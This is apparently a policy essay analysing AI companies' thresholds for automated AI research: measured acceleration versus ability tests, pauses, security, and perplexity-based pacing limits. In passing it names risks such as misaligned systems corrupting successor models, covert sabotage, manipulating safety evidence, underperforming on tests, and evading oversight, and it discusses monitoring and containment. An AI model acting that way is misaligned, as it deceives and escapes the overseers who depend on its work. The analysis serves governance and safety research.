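*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) supports this reading. It translates companies' cyber thresholds into expected harm, but does not model any specific way that automated AI research could cause harm. Instead, it proposes measuring AI progress, establishing the normal trend and checking whether a new model breaks it, which would detect only the speed of progress.

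The objection is partly right. If Anthropic deleted its AI R&D threshold, its threshold for misaligned systems would still cover a model that corrupts its successors. But the objection is weaker against other companies. Amazon has only three critical thresholds, and *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* lists covert sabotage among the reasons for the one on automated research. Without that threshold, Amazon might have nothing that covers this risk.

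Even at Anthropic, the AI R&D threshold covers more than the speed of progress. Its recommendations on state-backed attackers and on the chief executive address theft and the concentration of power, and have no counterpart under the threshold for misaligned systems. Anthropic also calls for stricter standards of evidence at the AI R&D threshold. It reasons that once AI systems do most of the research behind a safety assessment, a misaligned system could have manipulated the evidence. This concern would remain even if progress were slow, because it is about who produces the evidence.

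These reasons support only the full-substitution half of Anthropic's threshold, which applies when models can replace the company's researchers. They do little to explain why the company also needs a criterion based on dramatic acceleration. Speed is probably the only distinct reason for that criterion, but a concern about speed need not assume an explosion. In the vaccine example, doubling the pace once was enough to leave a country unprotected. A threshold for biological weapons can show that a model has become dangerous, and measuring speed helps predict how soon the next danger will come.

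### Leaving it to ordinary law

Critics may say that without an explosion, legislators will have time to deal with problems as they appear. Law has clear advantages over a safety framework, since it binds even companies that have no framework, and a company cannot rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Law has also started to address automated research. California's rule on internal use, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* quotes, specifically includes the risk that a model gets around oversight.

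But legislators need to know what to regulate. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal AI research or don't specify what companies should measure. Thresholds help specify what to measure. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that companies' frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act. Companies therefore had to try out thresholds before legislators could build on them.

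Progress might be fast even without an explosion, although the reply also assumes it would be slow. In the earlier example with r at 0.7, software became 32 times as efficient in just under 300 days, while progress was slowing the whole time. Few legislatures could pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it in that time.

If progress is slow, however, the reply is a good one. Legislators could then replace voluntary thresholds with public rules, and the companies' own promises would matter much less. That is a reason to move the thresholds into law. Anthropic itself says its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the leading developers.

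### Whether the argument proves too much

Expected-value arguments can seem to justify precautions against almost anything. If a catastrophe in the worked example cost $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, a halt would be better if the probability of an explosion were above about 2%. A critic could assume even greater damage and demand a halt for a danger that almost nobody believes in.

Karnofsky limits the argument with five criteria for a threshold. The threat model must be plausible, the possible damage must be very high, and the safeguards must be hard to put in place. The description must also be precise enough to guide the design of tests, and the capability must have some chance of appearing relatively soon. Fraud, for example, may not qualify. If AI made it easier, the first cases would lead banks to invest in better detection before the losses became enormous, so nobody would need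 to prepare years ahead.

Automated AI research meets most of these criteria fairly well. Companies are already automating parts of it, they can test models on research tasks, and strong security takes a long time to build. It meets the damage criterion less well, since nobody has estimated with any confidence how much damage it could do. The criteria also leave room for judgement. Karnofsky's list includes AI that is extremely good at persuading people, a category that OpenAI dropped under similar criteria.

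The objection therefore doesn't defeat the case for tests, security and reporting, whose burdens are small enough to justify without assuming enormous damage. It does defeat a case for a long halt that rests only on the size of the possible catastrophe, because anyone who gives weight to unlikely disasters from continuing should also give weight to those from stopping. A halt could also do enormous harm. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures by years or decades, and Anthropic argues that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace.

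### False alarms and established companies

A false alarm is expensive if the response is a halt. In the worked example, if the probability of an explosion is 20%, a company that halts will spend $30 billion, and four times out of five it will have avoided only $5 billion of expected damage. The lost research could include work on medicine or AI safety.

A costly response also makes the threshold a less reliable warning, because the company that pays for the response usually decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund report that this conflict of interest was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its framework. Crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had. The new framework attaches lighter duties to the threshold, which makes an honest declaration easier. But they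 worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because it no longer implies that it will pause if it cannot keep the risks low.

In a research note, Davidson suggests a way to limit the harm from false alarms while keeping the pause. If a model passes a test that triggers a pause, but the company doubts that the model can speed up research much, the company could give a few employees access and run a randomised trial. If the trial showed little effect, the company could resume development and review the decision every month for six months. It would then lose weeks or months of work to a false alarm, which still matters in a close race.

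Thresholds could also protect leading companies from competition. Building security against a hostile state costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow down every company except a favoured one. They propose applying the strongest reporting and auditing rules only to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research or above some meaningful level of ability. Anthropic similarly recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. These exemptions would help start-ups with weak models, but not a new company about to catch up with the leaders.

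Secrecy creates a further problem that exemptions would not solve. A company that keeps its best research model in-house to protect it from theft also keeps it from competitors, and can use it to extend its lead. Security against theft can therefore add to the concentration of power that defenders of the threshold want to prevent. Davidson recommends that a responsible outside organisation approve such a company's most important decisions, including any decision to improve its AI rapidly. That would limit how the company could use its advantage without removing the advantage itself.

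## How takeoff speed affects where the threshold is set

Safety frameworks rely on if-then commitments, in which a company promises a certain response if a model reaches a certain capability level. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, describes this approach as compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress, because nobody has to act until a model reaches the level. That is true of the decision to have an AI R&D threshold, since some of the reasons for one hold at any takeoff speed (how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it). But how high a company should set the threshold, what evidence would show that a model has crossed it, and what the company should do next all depend partly on that speed.

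### How much progress happens during the wait

While a company waits for a lagging indicator to confirm an acceleration, its AI keeps improving. OpenAI's lagging indicator for its Critical level requires progress to run at five times the 2024 pace for "several months". If "several" means six, the company will make two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace (6 × 5 = 30 months) before it confirms that it has reached the level. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, rounds this up to about three years.

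If progress were steadily twice as fast, the same six months would bring only 12 months of progress at the old pace, six more than the company would have made anyway. If it were five times as fast, the gain would be 24 months.

Waiting is riskier if the pace of progress keeps rising. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The pace passes twice its initial level after about ten and a half months and five times that level after about 15. If a company starts a six-month wait when the pace passes twice its initial level, it will make progress during the wait that would have taken about 21 months at the initial pace. By the end of the wait, the pace will be nearly seven times its initial level.

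If the company starts a six-month wait when progress is at five times its former pace, the equation gives infinite efficiency less than four months later, before the wait ends. Real software would reach some limit first, but most of the explosion would be over before the company had six months of data. A three-month wait would end in time, but by then the company would have made more progress than it would have made in two years at the former pace.

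| Pace during a six-month wait | Former progress made during the wait | Pace at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, twofold | 12 months | Twofold |
| Steady, fivefold | 30 months | Fivefold |
| Rising from twofold | About 21 months | Nearly sevenfold |
| Rising from fivefold | No finite figure | Software reaches its limits first |

The last two rows include only software progress and assume r stays at about 1.4. If r were below 1, progress would slow during the wait, and waiting would matter much less.

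The company also needs time to respond. If strong security takes 18 months to build and AI progress holds steady at twice its former pace, AI will advance as much in those 18 months as it previously would have in three years. At five times the former pace, it will advance as much as it would have in seven and a half years. A trigger based on measured acceleration therefore gives useful warning only if takeoff is fairly slow or the company has already prepared its safeguards.

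Slow measurement is a problem even at today's pace of AI progress. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models helped with biology, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. The company plans to publish its Risk Reports every three to six months. If progress became five times faster, each report would have to cover as much progress as now happens in 15 to 30 months.

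### Twofold or fivefold

A fivefold trigger is further from a twofold one than the numbers suggest. In Anthropic's example, computing power and software normally contribute equally to progress and only software speeds up, so:

software speed-up = 2 × overall speed-up − 1

Software progress therefore has to become nine times as fast to make overall progress five times as fast, and three times as fast to double it. Davidson and Houlden's simulations start with software progress about eight times as fast immediately after full automation, which by this formula makes overall progress about 4.5 times as fast. So a company could automate all of its AI research and still fall just short of OpenAI's lagging indicator.

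This is a good argument for a lower trigger, but a lower trigger is easier to set off by accident. The jump in Anthropic's scores in April, which the company later judged to be a one-time event, made its trend line between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep. That would probably have set off a simple twofold trigger, but not a fivefold one. Anthropic's actual threshold avoids this problem because it also requires that automation plausibly caused the acceleration, but outsiders find that judgement hard to check.

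The LessWrong critique argues that even a fivefold acceleration might be within measurement error. It cites Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly training becomes more efficient, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The top of that range is about three times the bottom. An error that large could easily hide a twofold acceleration or be mistaken for one, but it would not by itself be mistaken for a fivefold acceleration. The critique's argument is stronger for improvements made after the main training run, which researchers measure less precisely.

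Someone who expects a fast takeoff has reason to prefer a twofold trigger and accept false alarms, while someone who expects a slow takeoff can wait for a clearer signal.

### Testing ability instead of pace

A test used as a leading indicator can give warning before progress accelerates, even if the acceleration would be sudden. But a model may pass the test without any acceleration following, for instance because experiments are the bottleneck or because the test omits part of the job that AI still does badly.

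Anthropic's experience shows that such a warning can be hard to interpret. If the company had promised to halt when a model passed nearly all of its automated research tests, Mythos Preview would have triggered a halt in April 2026, although Anthropic judged that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. The tests gave about seven months' warning if the forecast behind the company's November verdict is right, and a false alarm if it is wrong.

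A leading indicator can also come too late to be a useful warning. The LessWrong critique makes this objection to OpenAI's indicator, which requires a "superhuman research-scientist agent". Large numbers of AI systems only as good as OpenAI's current researchers might already speed up research a great deal, and Anthropic's full-substitution criterion would apply at that earlier point.

### What OpenAI's Critical level leaves undefined

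The LessWrong critique also objects that nobody could tell whether OpenAI had reached the Critical level. The company's Preparedness Framework gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation of improvement, but it doesn't explain how to recognise an equivalent step between later models. It also doesn't specify how many months "several" means, or name a test for a superhuman research scientist. The critique adds that the framework never defines the standard that safeguards must meet before a halt can end. OpenAI would then decide both when a halt begins and what would end it.

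Outside evaluators could make those decisions more credible. According to the critique, the system card for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and models that deliberately underperform on tests, but none for self-improvement. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. It must first acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. The critique calls this an escape hatch. The conditions do restrict OpenAI, but the company itself decides whether it has met the last one.

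The critique proposes a simpler rule, under which OpenAI would halt when an independent body found that its models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person two months. A good researcher needs roughly that long to write a paper for a leading AI conference. The rule is meant to leave about two years to prepare if the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.5 months, but that may be optimistic. Two months is about 330 working hours, and in early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time. Getting from 12 to 330 hours takes just under five doublings, or about 17 months.

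An outsider's measurement would be much harder to dispute than the word "superhuman". But METR's tests were already too short to measure Mythos Preview fully, so a company couldn't use this rule until someone had built and checked much longer tests. The two-month limit is also somewhat arbitrary, by the critique's own account, and a model could reach it without speeding up AI progress.

### Forethought's combination of pace and ability

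Forethought's 2025 research note, by Davidson, combines the two kinds of evidence. It sets the dangerous level at AI that could triple the pace of a company's software progress compared with 2020–23. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability had been halving every 12 months, it would then halve every four months, falling to an eighth in a year. By the formula above, tripling the pace of software progress is equivalent to Anthropic's doubling of the overall pace. Davidson thinks AI would probably have to automate more than three quarters of AI research tasks to produce this speedup.

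Davidson wants companies to act before they reach that level, when they see either of two warning signs. One is that AI has plausibly doubled the pace of software progress, so that the company makes three years' worth in 18 months or less. The long period guards against a lucky streak, but a company whose pace doubled in January might not see the sign until the middle of the following year. Davidson would therefore accept a year's worth of progress in six months if AI is very likely the cause. Companies would measure their software progress every two months.

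That sign would be of little use if progress jumped almost directly from its normal pace to three times that pace. Davidson's other warning sign is therefore a test of ability, meant to rule out a sudden acceleration. A company might give a model ten AI research tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them on its own could not speed up progress significantly. For the test to work, it must be very implausible that a model could fail it and still triple the pace of software progress. Passing would be much weaker evidence that a model could cause such a speedup, so a company could replace the test with a harder one as models came close to passing it.

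If a company saw either sign, it would pause development unless it already had several protections. Its security would have to withstand attacks by a well-funded state and by its own best AI systems. It would also need enough alignment work, containment and monitoring to keep a misaligned system from corrupting its successors, and outside approval for its most important decisions.

Davidson gives lower priority to a speed limit based on how fast the company could improve its models while its safety procedures still worked. Faster progress might, for example, require more frequent tests and leave employees too little time to report that the company was breaking its own rules. The company could exceed the limit if keeping to it would mean falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, an exception like OpenAI's. The suggestion Davidson is least sure about is that companies should use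 at least twice as much computing power for AI doing alignment research as for AI improving capabilities.

This design works better than a single indicator when nobody knows whether takeoff will be gradual or sudden. It also makes an unnecessary pause more likely, since either indicator alone can trigger one. Davidson accepts that risk because progress at three times the pace could be extremely dangerous and might soon become even faster. He concedes, though, that very rapid progress from software alone "may well never happen".

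### Matching the response to the evidence

A company can justify reporting on its research even if it has very little confidence in the explosion model. If progress turns out to be slow, the reports will help to show it. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research spending goes to people, experiments and running AI researchers, because those figures would improve estimates of r. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI wants regulators to make AI developers publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

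A written safety case requires somewhat more confidence, because spending time arguing that a particular kind of harm is unlikely makes sense only if the harm is plausible. But research can continue while the company writes the case, and the company can revise the case when it learns more.

The value of a halt depends heavily on how fast AI would have progressed without it. A two-month halt holds back two months of progress at the normal pace, but ten months' worth at five times that pace. A company therefore needs some confidence about the pace ahead before it can judge whether two months of preparation are worth the delay. As intermediate responses, Chan and colleagues suggest limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, isolated environments for automated research, and ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre.

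Strong security takes far longer to put in place than a halt, so a company could start the security work when a model passes an ability test and wait to halt until it has measured an acceleration. If takeoff is gradual, this lets the company prepare early without also halting early.

If takeoff is sudden, the measurements could come too late, and a company that wanted to halt in time would have to rely on the ability test. OpenAI's framework requires such a halt when a model meets the leading indicator. Of all the choices in the current thresholds, this one depends most on how fast one expects takeoff to be, because someone who expected a gradual acceleration could wait for better evidence. The danger of sabotage, which requires no acceleration, could also justify an early halt, but the risk OpenAI gives for the Critical level begins with "a major acceleration in the rate of AI R&D".

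### The dispute over pacing limits

The latest proposals would have companies agree in advance on how capable their AI may become. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits, which would change over time, on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Downes (2026), a short commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". That is a fair worry if companies can raise the limits whenever they like, but a limit that rises only when safeguards improve would still restrain them.

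Such a limit needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity earlier that month. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Here it would be measured after the model's initial training on huge amounts of data and before any later training. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions.

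Perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on computing power because it also falls when a company improves its software without changing its chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate measure and quotes a METR employee who prefers it to computing power for this reason.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

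Taken at face value, this would exceed the fivefold pace in OpenAI's lagging indicator. But the indicator requires AI to have caused the acceleration, and the loss could also have fallen faster because OpenAI used more computing power or better data. The framework also doesn't specify what fall in loss, if any, counts as a generation of improvement. This vagueness, which the LessWrong critique criticized in May, makes the indicator hard to apply to the most striking acceleration OpenAI has published.

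Perplexity can also stay about the same when capabilities improve greatly. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, although their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts after the initial training. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation of improvement. Because OpenAI released o1 between GPT-4o and o3, a limit on loss might not have detected that step.

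Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Companies could respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, which, as Lorica notes, has its own alignment problems. They could also look for better training methods while the limit held, then advance quickly once it rose.

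*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines a simple perplexity limit, under which companies would train no model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think the limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing AI. One weakness is that companies could game it. For example, a model that never learned to use the letter "z" would predict ordinary text worse, and so have a higher perplexity, but it could still be extremely capable. They still think a perplexity limit is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it involves a definite number.

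Pachocki had already acknowledged other difficulties. Companies' figures are hard to compare, and a given perplexity does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, because some text is impossible to predict. So even people who agree that companies should pace AI development disagree about which measurement the limits should be based on.

### Data that would make the choice easier

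Better measures of oversight could make a threshold less dependent on takeoff speed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap could widen whether takeoff is fast or slow, for example if a company gave AI agents more authority and assigned fewer people to check their work. A widening gap is also closer to the harm OpenAI describes at the Critical level, where people can no longer identify and reduce new risks, than a speed-up is.

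To estimate the gap, companies could recheck finished work and count the errors their reviewers missed. They could also record attempts by AI systems to subvert the research process, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and what each system has permission to do. These figures would be most useful together. If AI made more of the important decisions while defects in its work became more common, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

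Other proposed measurements would show how far automation has gone and how it affects progress. Companies could run randomised trials that compare people working with and without AI, and test models separately on safety research and capabilities research. If AI sped up capabilities research much more than safety research, a company might need to set its threshold at a lower overall pace of progress. The number of researchers and the share of spending on computing power would help show whether AI was replacing people.

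Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so governments could collect it confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Outside groups could use public sources to estimate staff numbers and how companies use computing power. A company would still have to decide when to act on the figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that the proposal sets no clear level at which automation becomes excessive, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what values of its published automation figures would trigger limits.
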